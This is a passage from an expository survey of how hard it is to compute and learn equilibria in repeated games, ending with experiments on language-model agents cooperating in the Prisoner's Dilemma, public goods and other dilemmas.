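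A small error can greatly change this highest total. Suppose players 1 and 2 play a zero-sum game, but player 1 can opt out, which gives both of them 0. Player 3 has no choices, and gets 1 when player 1 opts out and −1 otherwise. If player 1 can guarantee a millionth more than 0 by playing, player 1 almost never opts out in an exact equilibrium, and the total is −1. If not, opting out forever is an equilibrium with a total of 1. Even a rough estimate of the best total would therefore reveal whether player 1 can guarantee more than 0, which is as hard to determine as solving a mean-payoff game. In an ε-equilibrium, by contrast, player 1 can opt out and give up the millionth. Velner found a polynomial-time method for computing ε-equilibria whose total is within δ of the best that any ε-equilibrium achieves.

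Mean-payoff games are probably not NP-hard, because there is always a short, easily checked proof that a player can guarantee a given average or that the player cannot. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm, but Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, report that OpenAI announced a quasi-polynomial one in September 2026. Velner's translation extends that bound to exact equilibria of alternating-move games. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) covers mean-payoff games as a special case of a fixed-point problem. *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) gives algorithms whose expected running time is polynomial after small random changes to the input, so hard cases must be finely tuned.

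Dorfman and Zwick also proved that knowing the value of every position does not make the optimal strategies easier to find. In a mean-payoff game, someone could know exactly how low a punishment can push a player's payoff and still have no quick way to compute the punishment.

In two-player games with alternating moves, players often need to remember only the rival's latest action. Roth and colleagues generated 500,000 random games with three actions per player and 100,000 with four. Every one had an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes and each responds only to the rival's latest action. However, Vladimir Gurvich constructed a game with three actions per player that has no such equilibrium.

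### Credible threats and impatient players

In a two-player game with average payoffs, players can carry out credible threats without lowering their own long-run payoffs. With a fixed discount factor, losses from punishing reduce the punisher's overall payoff, and the deviator may care too little about the future for any punishment to deter them.

Impatience alone can make two-player repeated games hard again. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player who deviates in the first round can lose at most γ in later rounds. The first-round mixed actions in an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game must therefore form an equilibrium of the stage game with an error of at most (γ + ε)/(1 − γ). This is about 0.02 when γ and ε are both 0.01. So Rubinstein's quasi-polynomial lower bound for one-shot games also holds for two-player repeated games when γ and ε are small enough, under the same hypothesis.

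In 1990 Dilip Abreu, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti published a method for finding the payoffs of all subgame-perfect equilibria at a given γ. After any history, the rest of the game has the same structure as the whole game, so the payoffs that players expect from the next round onwards must also be equilibrium payoffs. *An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (2010) explains how this circular property leads to an algorithm.

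The algorithm starts with a set W that is certain to contain every equilibrium payoff, such as the set of all feasible payoffs, and removes what it cannot justify. A list of payoffs v survives a pass if there are an outcome a and a list of future payoffs w in W such that

v = (1 − γ)u(a) + γw

and, for every player i,

(1 − γ)uᵢ(a) + γwᵢ ≥ (1 − γ)dᵢ(a) + γmᵢ.

Here dᵢ(a) is the most that player i can get in one round by deviating from a, and mᵢ is the lowest payoff for i in W, and so the harshest threat that the algorithm has not yet ruled out. The survivors become the new W, and the algorithm repeats the test.

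In the two construction firms' Prisoner's Dilemma with γ = 0.45, the lowest feasible payoff is 0, so m starts at 0. A firm can always get at least 1 in the current round, so each pass removes payoffs below 0.55 + 0.45m. The lowest remaining payoff therefore rises to 0.55 after the first pass, to about 0.80 after the second, and towards 1 after that. Permanent cooperation is worth 3, while deviating from it is worth 0.55 · 5 + 0.45m.

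| Pass | Harshest remaining threat m | Value of deviating | Does cooperation survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.75 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.55 | 2.998 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.7975 | 3.109 | No |

With γ = 1/2, deviating is never worth more than 3, so no pass rules out cooperation. This agrees with the threshold for grim trigger. The lowest payoff approaches 1 without reaching it, so a computer has to stop early and return a set that may be slightly too large.

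The basic version considers only pure actions, so in rock-paper-scissors it returns an empty set. It also needs the set of equilibrium payoffs to be convex, which the players can ensure by using public random signals to choose between continuations. A later variant returns a set that also contains the payoffs of all mixed equilibria.

In 2014, Abreu and Yuliy Sannikov made the method much faster for two players who observe each other's actions and share public random signals. They proved that the payoffs of unmixed equilibria form a polygon with at most three times as many corners as the stage game has outcomes. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four outcomes, so its polygon has at most 12 corners, whatever the value of γ. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) computes an upper bound on the payoff set when players see only a noisy public signal of what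 happened. It handles up to three actions per player, and the number of corners can grow exponentially during the computation.

### A known last round

In the last round of a game with a known end, players can't threaten future punishment, so in every Nash equilibrium the mixed actions they reach in that round must form an equilibrium of the stage game. A fast algorithm for such games could therefore be used to find a one-shot equilibrium, by simulating play up to the last round and reading off the mixed actions there. This makes finding an exact equilibrium PPAD-hard again for two players. The same argument covers small errors, because an ε-equilibrium for the average payoff over T rounds allows each player an expected gain of at most Tε in the last round.

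Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, give the general rule that explains why cooperation unravels in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium of the stage game, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated game consists of a stage-game equilibrium in each round.

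When a game has equilibria with different payoffs, players can use the better ones as rewards. Yang and Rinard describe a game with one equilibrium that pays both players 2 and another that pays both 1. Another outcome pays both 3 but is not an equilibrium. The players can choose this outcome until two rounds remain and then play the better equilibrium twice. If anyone deviates, they switch to the worse equilibrium for the rest of the game. Over ten rounds, each player gets 28, compared with 20 from always playing the better equilibrium.

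Yang and Rinard found an exact test for whether a two-player stage game permits this kind of cooperation when repeated some number of times. Checking each length in turn would not settle the question, because the shortest repeated game that permits it can be arbitrarily long. They left open whether any algorithm can decide the question for more than two players.

### Players who cannot count to the end

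Cooperation can survive a known last round if the players are too simple to count the rounds. Abraham Neyman proved this in 1985 for finite automata playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the two firms meet 100 times and each must choose an automaton with at most 99 states. Both can choose grim trigger, which needs only two states.

The only profitable deviation is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last. (Defecting one round earlier gives 5 + 1 in the last two rounds, the same total as 3 + 3 from cooperating.) During those 99 rounds, the deviating automaton receives the same input every time, because its rival always cooperates. If it returned to an earlier state, it would cycle through the same cooperative states and never defect. It therefore needs 99 different cooperative states and one more for the defection, so an automaton with at most 99 states cannot deviate profitably.

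Neyman also showed that the players can get close to full cooperation when their automata have more states than there are rounds, as long as the number of states is at most a fixed power of the number of rounds. In 1994 Papadimitriou and Yannakakis extended this to any number of states that grows more slowly than exponentially. In such equilibria, the players must use states to remember an opening exchange of moves, which leaves too few to count down to the last round. An automaton with 2ᵀ − 1 states can carry out any strategy for T rounds, since it can have one state for every sequence of moves the rival might have made so far. Defection in every round is then the only equilibrium outcome again.

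### Best responses that no program can play

A computer can quickly find a best response to a finite automaton in an infinitely repeated game with average payoffs. The automaton's states form a network in which each of the other player's actions leads from one state to the next, and a best response is to reach the cycle with the highest average payoff and repeat it. Against some other programs, a best response exists but no program can play it. Dargaj and Simonsen showed that this can happen even in a Nash equilibrium under average payoffs.

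In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Column can use a numbered list of all possible computer programs to test Row in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Test t depends on what program t does when given its own number as input. If the program stops and outputs 0, Row must cooperate in the test round. If it stops with any other output, Row must defect. If it never stops, Row may do either.

Column doesn't know the right answers in advance, but can run the programs a little longer after every round and check Row's past answers. This eventually exposes any mistake, and Column then defects forever. As long as Column has found no mistake, both players cooperate outside the test rounds. The tests become so rare that they don't affect the average payoff, so Row gets 3 by passing all of them. A correct list of answers exists, so a best response does too.

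Suppose a program for Row could pass every test. Someone could then write a second program that takes a number t, works out Row's answer to test t, and outputs 1 if Row cooperates and 0 if Row defects. This second program also has a number, say k. If it outputs 0 on input k, Row should cooperate in test k, but an output of 0 means Row defects. If it outputs 1, Row should defect but cooperates. Row fails test k either way, so no program can pass every test.

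Dargaj and Simonsen showed that an equilibrium like this exists whenever Row has at least two actions and some equilibrium gives Row more than the unmixed minmax value. Knoblauch had earlier found a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma with a best response that no program can play, and Nachbar and Zame proved similar results for discounted payoffs. But with discounting, a program can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff by storing the right answers to enough early tests. Under average payoffs, a late mistake lowers the payoff as much as an early one. Fortnow and Whang constructed a polynomial-time program for the Prisoner's Dilemma against which no program's response is even approximately optimal in the long run.

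## Whether learning can find an equilibrium, 2007 to 2026

The algorithms described so far compute an equilibrium from the payoff table before anyone plays. Players can also start without an equilibrium and adjust their behaviour as they play. With any number of players, simple learning rules quickly reach a correlated equilibrium of the stage game, but such an equilibrium leaves out most of the cooperation that repetition makes possible.

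### Playing without regret

A player's external regret after T rounds is the extra payoff that the best single action would have earned if the player had used it in every round and the others had moved exactly as they did:

max over b of the sum over t of [uᵢ(b, aᵗ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵗ)],

where aᵗ lists everyone's actions in round t. Swap regret allows more alternatives, because the player may replace each action with a different one throughout. Suppose a player who earns 1 for matching a rival plays heads, heads, tails, tails, while the rival plays tails, tails, heads, heads. The player earns nothing. Always playing heads would have earned 2, so the external regret is 2. Exchanging heads and tails would have earned 4, so the swap regret is 4.

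A learning rule has no regret if its expected regret per round tends to 0 whatever the other players do. One such rule gives every action a weight. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with what the action would have earned, then picks the next action with probability proportional to its weight. With n actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and the right growth rate, the expected external regret after T rounds is at most √(T · ln(n)/2). With 100 actions, about 230 rounds are enough to bring the expected regret per round down to 0.1, regardless of the number of players.

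Suppose that every player's average external regret is at most ε, and that a mediator picks a past round at random and tells each player to repeat their action from that round. A player who ignored the mediator and always played b would gain, on average, exactly their average regret for b, which is at most ε. The record of play is therefore an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. If the players also have low swap regret, it is an approximate correlated equilibrium, because no player would gain much by disobeying even after hearing their recommended action. The players don't need a real mediator, because they can correlate their actions by reacting to the same history. For example, two players' actions are correlated if both players choose one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds.

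This works because each player has a short list of actions. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) studied games in which players choose points from a high-dimensional region. They proved that computing an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026), by the same group, shows that any learning rule needs exponentially many rounds to guarantee small swap regret in such games.

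### Why low regret leads to defection

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* uses a Prisoner's Dilemma to illustrate the problem. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

Always defecting would have earned a player 0.4 more in each round where both players cooperated and 0.2 more in each round where only that player cooperated. A player with an average external regret of 0.01 can therefore have cooperated in at most 5% of rounds. As average regret tends to 0, so does the share of rounds in which the player cooperates. Swap regret is never lower than external regret, so minimizing it leads to the same result.

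Two players who use tit-for-tat each earn 0.6 per round, three times the 0.2 they would earn from mutual defection. Yet each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because regret is calculated as if the rival would have kept cooperating with a constant defector. A tit-for-tat player would actually have defected from the second round on, so the constant defector would have earned 1 in the first round and 0.2 in each later round.

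### Learning rules as strategies

A learning rule is itself a strategy for the repeated game, so we can ask whether it is a best reply when all the other players use it. Borgs and colleagues concluded from the kibitzer theorem that, unless PPAD problems are easy, no computationally efficient rule is a best reply to itself in every game with three or more players. The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose that a rule works for every three-player payoff table and takes polynomial time per round, and that no player can gain more than ε by abandoning it while the other two use it.
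2. Three copies of the rule are then an ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. Printing them takes almost no computation.
3. Let the copies play the kibitzer's version of a hard two-player game. The extraction algorithm of Borgs and colleagues then recovers an approximate equilibrium of the two-player game.
4. This would solve every problem in PPAD in randomized polynomial time.

So for any such rule, there is a game in which some player does better by abandoning it. In matching pennies, for instance, two learners' long-run frequencies can approach one half while their mixed actions in individual rounds stay away from one half. A kibitzer who runs copies of their programs can exploit each round separately.

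The argument requires discounting, but it also covers patient players. If a rule needs polynomially many rounds to learn, the theorem still applies when γ is close enough to 1 to make those rounds unimportant. With average payoffs instead of discounted ones, the ever-longer exhaustive search described earlier is a best reply to itself, but it may take exponentially many rounds to play well.

Before this result, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, constructed learning rules that are approximate best replies to each other in every two-player game, even though the players start without knowing the payoffs. Both players see all actions and payoffs after each round and care about average payoffs. With k actions each, the players proceed as follows.

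1. They try every pair of actions once, which takes k² rounds.
2. They compute a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, using the same method so that they find the same one, and play it from then on.
3. If one player refuses to explore, the other switches to punishment.

The punisher may not know the whole payoff table yet, so it assumes that every unseen outcome gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff. It then uses a linear program to compute the harshest punishment under this optimistic assumption. If the deviator keeps earning more than the punisher expects, the players must have reached an unseen outcome, which the punisher then adds to the table. This can happen at most k² times, so the deviator's average payoff falls to about the minmax value within polynomially many rounds.

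This result does not contradict the one by Borgs and colleagues, because the assumptions differ:

- There is only one punisher. Brafman and Tennenholtz note that with more players, the punishers would have to communicate and act as one, or find unmixed punishments that are harsh enough.
- "Efficient" refers to the number of rounds. The second step requires a one-shot Nash equilibrium, which is hard to compute.
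- Under average payoffs, the cost of exploring disappears.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these rules lead to mutual defection, the only stage-game equilibrium. A second version achieves the highest total payoff using side payments. If the best outcome gives the players 8 and 0, and each can guarantee 2 alone, the first can pay the second 4. This version needs only the best outcome and the two minmax values, not a Nash equilibrium, so its computations are also easy.

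Both versions can fail if players cannot see each other's payoffs. Suppose Row doesn't know whether the game is A or B.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | Row 6; Column 0 in A, 9 in B | Row 0; Column 100 in A, 1 in B |
| **Row plays bottom** | Row 5; Column −100 in A, 11 in B | Row 1; Column 500 in A, 10 in B |

The only equilibrium of A is bottom right, and the only equilibrium of B is top left. Row's payoffs are the same in both games, so in game B Column can act as if the game were A. Play then settles at bottom right, where Column gets 10 instead of 9 and Row gets 1 instead of 6. No pair of learning rules can both reach the equilibrium of each game and remove Column's incentive to do this. This problem does not arise if the players always receive identical payoffs. They can act at random for a while, and then each can repeat the action they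 played when the best payoff first occurred.

### Regret that counts the opponents' reactions

In the 2026 work on adaptive opponents, repeated policy regret replaces external regret. Repeated policy regret compares a player's expected total payoff with what the best alternative strategy would have earned if the opponents had responded to it.

By this measure, tit-for-tat does well against itself. Defecting in two successive rounds earns 1 + 0.2, while cooperating first and defecting one round later earns 0.6 + 1, so postponing a defection always earns more. The best alternative is to defect only in the last round, which gains 0.4 in total, so regret never exceeds 0.4 however long the game lasts, and average regret tends to 0.

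No learner can keep this regret low against every opponent. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe one opponent who cooperates forever if the player cooperates first and defects forever otherwise, and another who does the opposite. The player has to move before knowing which one it faces, and a wrong first move lowers its payoff in every later round. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* uses a similar opponent to prove that the regret can grow in proportion to T unless the opponents' memory is limited.

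The alternative strategies must also be limited in how quickly they change and how much they remember. Suppose a player guesses which side of a coin an opponent will show, and the opponent always shows the side that the player is less likely to guess. The player is wrong at least half the time, but an alternative strategy that could change freely between rounds would have been right every time. An unchanging strategy could do the same if it remembered the whole history, because the length of the history gives the round number.

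The limit on memory requires that if two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action after one of them is at least 1 − λ^(L+1) times its probability after the other, for some fixed λ below 1. Older events must therefore matter exponentially less. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger violate this condition because a single defection switches them from certain cooperation to certain defection.

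Even under these conditions, the regret is hard to minimize. Expected payoffs depend on products of the player's probabilities from successive rounds, so gradual improvement can get stuck at a poor strategy. The paper presents three algorithms.

- **With an oracle.** The player calls on a hypothetical subroutine that solves such optimization problems. The method needs only the conditions above, but the subroutine may be intractable.
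- **One round at a time.** The player considers changing the strategy in a single round and leaving it unchanged in all others. This "local" regret is linear in the change, so the player can reduce it in small steps. The error bound grows exponentially with the number of rounds the player remembers, though that number needs to grow only with log(1/ε).
- **Against slowly changing opponents.** The player treats the last M rounds as the state of a stochastic game and chooses how often each combination of state and action should occur. This makes the long-run payoff linear. The Prisoner's Dilemma has 64 states if M is 3. Every player must also give every action at least some minimum probability.

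The guarantee for the one-round method allows only very weak punishment. With two players, it requires λ to be at most 1/8, so the history can change a player's probability of cooperating by at most 1/15. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defection gains at least 0.2 immediately, and the reaction to it lowers the defector's payoff by less than 0.18 over all later rounds, so low local regret still means mutual defection. The method for slowly changing opponents allows much harsher punishment. If each action must have a probability of at least 5%, a player can cooperate 95% of the time after cooperation and 5% of the time after a defection.

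If every player has low repeated policy regret over some number of rounds, repeating their strategies from those rounds in a cycle forever gives an approximate subgame-perfect equilibrium under average payoffs. This equilibrium withstands only deviations that change slowly over time. If players had low local regret against alternatives that change quickly, the equilibrium would also withstand deviations that change just as quickly, but the paper has no algorithm that achieves such low regret.

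A separate algorithm finds an approximate subgame-perfect coarse correlated equilibrium of the repeated game. Its error shrinks in proportion to T^(−2/7), where T is the number of iterations, so making the error ten times smaller takes about 3,200 times as many iterations. The kibitzer theorem does not rule out such an algorithm, since the theorem concerns Nash equilibria.

The experiments use the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each choose stag or hare. Each gets 1 if both hunt stag and 0.5 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. Both matching outcomes are equilibria of the stage game, but hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter does so with a probability above 2/3. In 10,000 runs from random starting strategies, with 100,000 iterations each and a memory of one to three rounds, players who minimized local regret reached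 the better equilibrium more often. These runs show that learners can select a good equilibrium, but not that they can sustain cooperation with threats, because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium of the stage game.

### Several learners and one optimizer

Low regret can also protect a learner from an opponent who understands its learning rule. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online marketplace where sellers use pricing algorithms and the owner, called the optimizer, wants as much of their profit as possible. The sellers' learning rules are non-manipulable if the optimizer can do no better in the long run than by committing to one mixed action for every round.

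With a single learner, a no-regret rule is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret. Low external regret isn't enough, because many rules with only that property let a seller extract almost all the value of the trade from a buyer who uses them to learn.

With several learners, low swap regret is no longer enough either. Suppose two learners use a standard rule with no swap regret. Each earns 1 for matching the optimizer's choice of 0 or 1, and the optimizer earns 1 when the learners choose differently. If the optimizer alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to 50–50, and their independent choices differ about half the time. If the optimizer tosses a fair coin in every round instead, chance streaks pull both learners towards the same side, so they differ less often. A biased coin also makes them agree more often, so the optimizer does better by alternating than with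 any fixed mixed action. The proven advantage is only about 0.00001 per round, but it persists however long the game lasts.

Collina and colleagues show that learners can prevent this if they coordinate on a protocol in advance. They must know each other's payoffs but not the optimizer's. In every round, each learner computes the same Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game and plays its own part. This game gives the optimizer artificial payoffs that depend on how far past play has strayed from outcomes in which the learners play a Nash equilibrium against a fixed optimizer. After T rounds, the average distance from such outcomes, or mixtures of them, is at most √(2/T), which is 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. A further step lets the optimizer obtain any of these outcomes with a fixed mixed action, so changing strategy over time no longer gives it an advantage. Another addition lets learners detect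 when others abandon the protocol and then themselves switch to an ordinary rule with no swap regret. ChatGPT 5.6 produced the first version of the main algorithm.

Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round takes a lot of computation, and in general there is no efficient substitute. The proof takes any two-player game and adds an optimizer whose actions do not affect the learners' payoffs. The optimizer can suggest an alternative action for either learner, which gives it the same payoffs as the kibitzer, or do nothing and get 0.

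If the learners have no external regret, no fixed choice earns the optimizer more than 0 in the long run, since no single alternative action would have been better for a learner on average. If the learners are also non-manipulable, an optimizer who adapts cannot earn more than about 0 either. An optimizer who sees the learners' mixed actions can name the most profitable alternative in each round, and earns exactly the largest gain available to either learner. If these gains average at most ε, a round chosen at random has a gain of at most 2ε with probability at least 1/2, and the mixed actions in such a round are a 2ε-equilibrium of the original game. Fast learning rules that are non-manipulable and have no external regret would therefore solve every PPAD problem in randomized polynomial time.

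The two theorems use the kibitzer's payoffs differently.

| | Kibitzer theorem | Non-manipulability theorem |
|---|---|---|
| **Original players' payoffs** | Only transfers to and from the kibitzer | The same as in the two-player game |
| **Requirement** | All three strategies form an ε-equilibrium | Two learning rules limit every possible optimizer |
| **Payoff criterion** | Discounted | Average over polynomially many rounds |
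| **Error in the extracted equilibrium** | 16 times as large | 2 times as large |

The learners must meet a stronger requirement than equilibrium, because their rules have to work against optimizers with any payoffs and any strategy. This stronger requirement lets the proof work for average payoffs. The ever-longer exhaustive search does not avoid this result, because the guarantee has to hold after polynomially many rounds.

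Both proofs rely on the original players randomizing independently. If the learners share randomness that the optimizer cannot see, they can act as a single learner, and low swap regret is enough again. Halpern and colleagues' encrypted signals make the kibitzer's games easy in a similar way. Collina and colleagues point out that competing sellers may not trust each other enough to share randomness, and that regulators often restrict what competitors may tell each other.

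## What AI agents do in repeated games, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who want AI agents to cooperate have so far paid little attention to computational hardness. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) set out an agenda for the field and describe repetition as perhaps the best-known way to achieve cooperation. They point out that equilibria for two players are easier to compute in repeated games than in one-shot games, and add in parentheses that three or more players make this more complicated. *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2024) also mentions this advantage only for two players.

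Conitzer and Oesterheld give other reasons to doubt that repetition is enough. Some games happen only once, such as a nuclear war. Repeated games have so many equilibria that a player may not know which one to play. Cooperation also requires patience and a large enough benefit, and it can collapse when players are slow to learn of a defection.

Giving each agent good goals isn't enough to ensure a good outcome. Suppose two agents each supply part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if it chose the lower quality or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. An agent can gain in the same way from any tie above 0. Although both agents care mostly about quality, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each a payoff of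 2 and produces the worst possible service.

### Six language models in four dilemmas

CoopEval, whose four games and payoffs appeared earlier, tests whether language models can escape such traps. Tewolde and colleagues used six models from 2024 and 2025: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximize its own points. The prompts left out the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels to make the models less likely to repeat a textbook answer.

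When the models played each game only once, almost all of them defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in the two-player games and about a fifth of the time in the three-player public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in four ways.

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
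- **Reputation.** Players get new partners every round and see what those partners did before. A fuller version also shows how the partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation.** Players may let a mediator choose for them, and everyone knows the mediator's plan in advance.
- **Contracts.** Players may agree to binding payments that depend on their actions.

In the last two cases, every agent proposes a mediator or contract, and the agents vote on which one to use.

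Their theorem extends Friedman's result on returning to a known equilibrium beyond repetition, to the fuller version of reputation, mediation and contracts. For example, a mediator can cooperate on behalf of all players if they all delegate to it, and otherwise play the known equilibrium for those who did delegate.

A contract can make cooperation the best choice whatever the others do. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. Suppose a contract makes each player pay 2 to a rival who cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out. If only one does, the cooperator ends up with 2 and the defector with 1. A player now always gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting.

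The theorem starts from a known equilibrium, so it avoids the computation that the hardness results are about. It also doesn't eliminate bad equilibria, such as the one in which everyone defects forever.

The table below shows the average share of the possible gain that the models achieved, calculated from the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report. Mutual defection counts as 0% and full cooperation as 100%. Every combination of models played three times, except under reputation, where partners changed at random.

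| | Prisoner's Dilemma (2 players) | Trust game (2 players) | Traveler's Dilemma (2 players) | Public goods (3 players) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Played once** | 10% | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| **Repetition** | 77% | 89% | 36% | 33% |
| **Reputation** | 41% | 67% | 4% | 17% |
| **Reputation, fuller version** | 36% | 43% | 2% | 10% |
| **Mediation** | 83% | 81% | 67% | 47% |
| **Contracts** | 84% | 78% | 71% | 88% |

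### Why three players did worse

When the games were repeated, the models achieved on average 67% of the possible gain with two players and 33% with three. As noted earlier, computational difficulty can't explain failures in these games. Impatience can't explain them either, because the chance of another round was 80%, well above the 50% needed to sustain cooperation in the public goods game.

The number of players isn't the whole explanation either, because the two-player Traveler's Dilemma went almost as badly. In both games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before any other player could have provoked them. A few such models do more damage in larger groups because each group is more likely to include at least one of them. If three of the six models always defected in the first round, a quarter of all pairs would contain none of them, but only an eighth of all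 groups of three would.

Punishment is also less precise with three players. In the public goods game, a player who punishes a defector by no longer contributing lowers the payoffs of the defector and the innocent third player by 0.5 each per round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, punishment affects only the defector. The models' written reasoning suggests that they took little account of such effects. In the public goods game, about 90% of their explanations mentioned maximizing their own payoff, and comparatively few mentioned influencing the other players.

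Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most. After 1,000 steps, the average payoff in the repeated public goods game was 1.497 out of 1.5, although only the share of each model had changed. Groups of three suitable models can therefore cooperate almost perfectly, and the earlier low average came largely from mixed groups.

With three players, contracts raised the gain to 88%, the best result across the four games except for the trust game under repetition. Part of the reason may be that the agents voted on a single proposal before they played. Under repetition they couldn't agree on a plan first, so the experiment can't separate the effect of binding payments from the effect of choosing a plan together.

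### Agents that infer a strategy and respond

In CoopEval, the agents had to find a way to cooperate by themselves. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) asks whether agents that learn about each other as they play will reach an equilibrium of the repeated game. Kang calls an agent "reasonably reasoning" if it updates its beliefs about the others' strategies by the rules of probability and eventually responds almost optimally to those beliefs.

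Language models choose their answers partly at random, so Kang doesn't assume that they always find the best response to everything they believe. The agents in the model follow a simpler procedure:

1. Use the history to estimate the probability of each strategy on a finite list.
2. Draw one strategy from the list with these probabilities.
3. Play a best response to that strategy.

With payoffs between 0 and 1, this lowers the agent's payoff by at most the probability that two such draws differ. If the agent assigns 90% to one strategy and 10% to another, the bound is 1 − (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.18. At 99% and 1%, the bound is about 0.02.

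Kang proves that, for any ε above 0, play eventually comes close to an ε-equilibrium of the remaining game. The theorem covers any number of players with discounted payoffs, provided everyone sees every action. Each player's list must contain the strategies the others use, and the history must eventually rule out any strategy that would call for a different response. Another theorem covers players who must learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

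This doesn't contradict the result by Borgs and colleagues that no fast learning rule is a best reply to itself in every game with three or more players. Kang's theorem doesn't limit how many rounds the agents need or how long they take to compute a best response. It also excludes some games, which Kang describes as roughly those without an equilibrium in unmixed actions. An unmixed equilibrium is easy to find by checking every outcome in the payoff table. One of the excluded games is the kibitzer's version of matching pennies, where a player who commits to any fixed choice can lose 2 per round.

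The theorem does not guarantee cooperation either, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Kang shows separately that agents settle on a one-shot equilibrium if they predict only the next move and respond to it.

Kang tested these predictions in five two-player games, each between two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model. Each game ran for at least 200 rounds, with a 75% chance of continuing after each round from then on. The copies used one of three methods: answering directly with reasoning switched off, predicting the rival's next move and then choosing their own, or inferring which strategy on a list the rival was using and simulating future play to compare possible responses. Kang ran each combination 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

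All three methods usually led to outcomes consistent with some equilibrium, either one-shot or cooperative. In a second experiment, the prompt included a specific cooperative strategy for each player and an instruction to expect the rival to follow its strategy. Only the agents that inferred strategies and planned ahead reached the cooperative outcome. A third experiment hid the payoffs, so the agents had to learn them from noisy rewards.

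| Game | Inferring and planning, payoffs known | Inferring and planning, payoffs hidden | Better of the other two methods, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes (coordinating despite different preferences) | 100% | 78.6% | 0% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 99.5% | 72.7% | 15.0% |
| Promo (two firms that choose when to offer discounts) | 100% | 75.9% | 3.6% |
| Samaritan (a helper and a recipient who may shirk) | 99.5% | 79.1% | 5.0% |
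| Lemons (a seller who may offer poor quality) | 100% | 75.0% | 10.0% |

With known payoffs, the other two methods scored 0% in every game.

The Samaritan game is the most demanding test of punishment. If the game is played once, the helper helps and the recipient shirks, and both get 0. Under the target strategies the recipient works and gets −1, so going back to the one-shot equilibrium would reward shirking. The helper instead threatens to stop helping, which would leave the recipient with −2. The planning agents almost always stayed on the target path, but the scores don't show how often they had to carry out the threat.

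These experiments test whether agents can follow an equilibrium described to them. The agents didn't have to find one or agree on which to play, and a simulation did much of the planning. The 0% scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma are hard to compare with the 77% in CoopEval, because Kang's game lasted over ten times as long, took 5 points from a betrayed cooperator and was played by a single small model.

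### Agreeing on the same equilibrium

Agents from different developers may each choose a reasonable equilibrium and still fail to cooperate because their choices don't match. As shown earlier, even two programs that aim for nearly identical divisions of the gains can end up punishing each other. A match becomes less likely as the number of agents grows. If each agent independently picks one of four equally appealing equilibria at random, two agents match a quarter of the time, three match one time in 16, and ten match about one time in 260,000.

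Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, discuss the problem that players may be unable to reach a good equilibrium even when one exists. In their model, players promise each other payments in small steps before a one-shot game, and any player can end the process. If someone deviates, the others stop and play an equilibrium that is worse for the deviator. Starting from almost any stage-game equilibrium, the players can reach any outcome that maximizes total payoff and that everyone prefers to that equilibrium.

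Players might not discover such a scheme by themselves, and each would prefer the version that gives them the largest share. Geffner and colleagues therefore publish instructions for the players and suggest a default division, such as equal shares of the gain, if nobody has agreed on one. Such defaults require a standard that developers share, but they take almost no computation.

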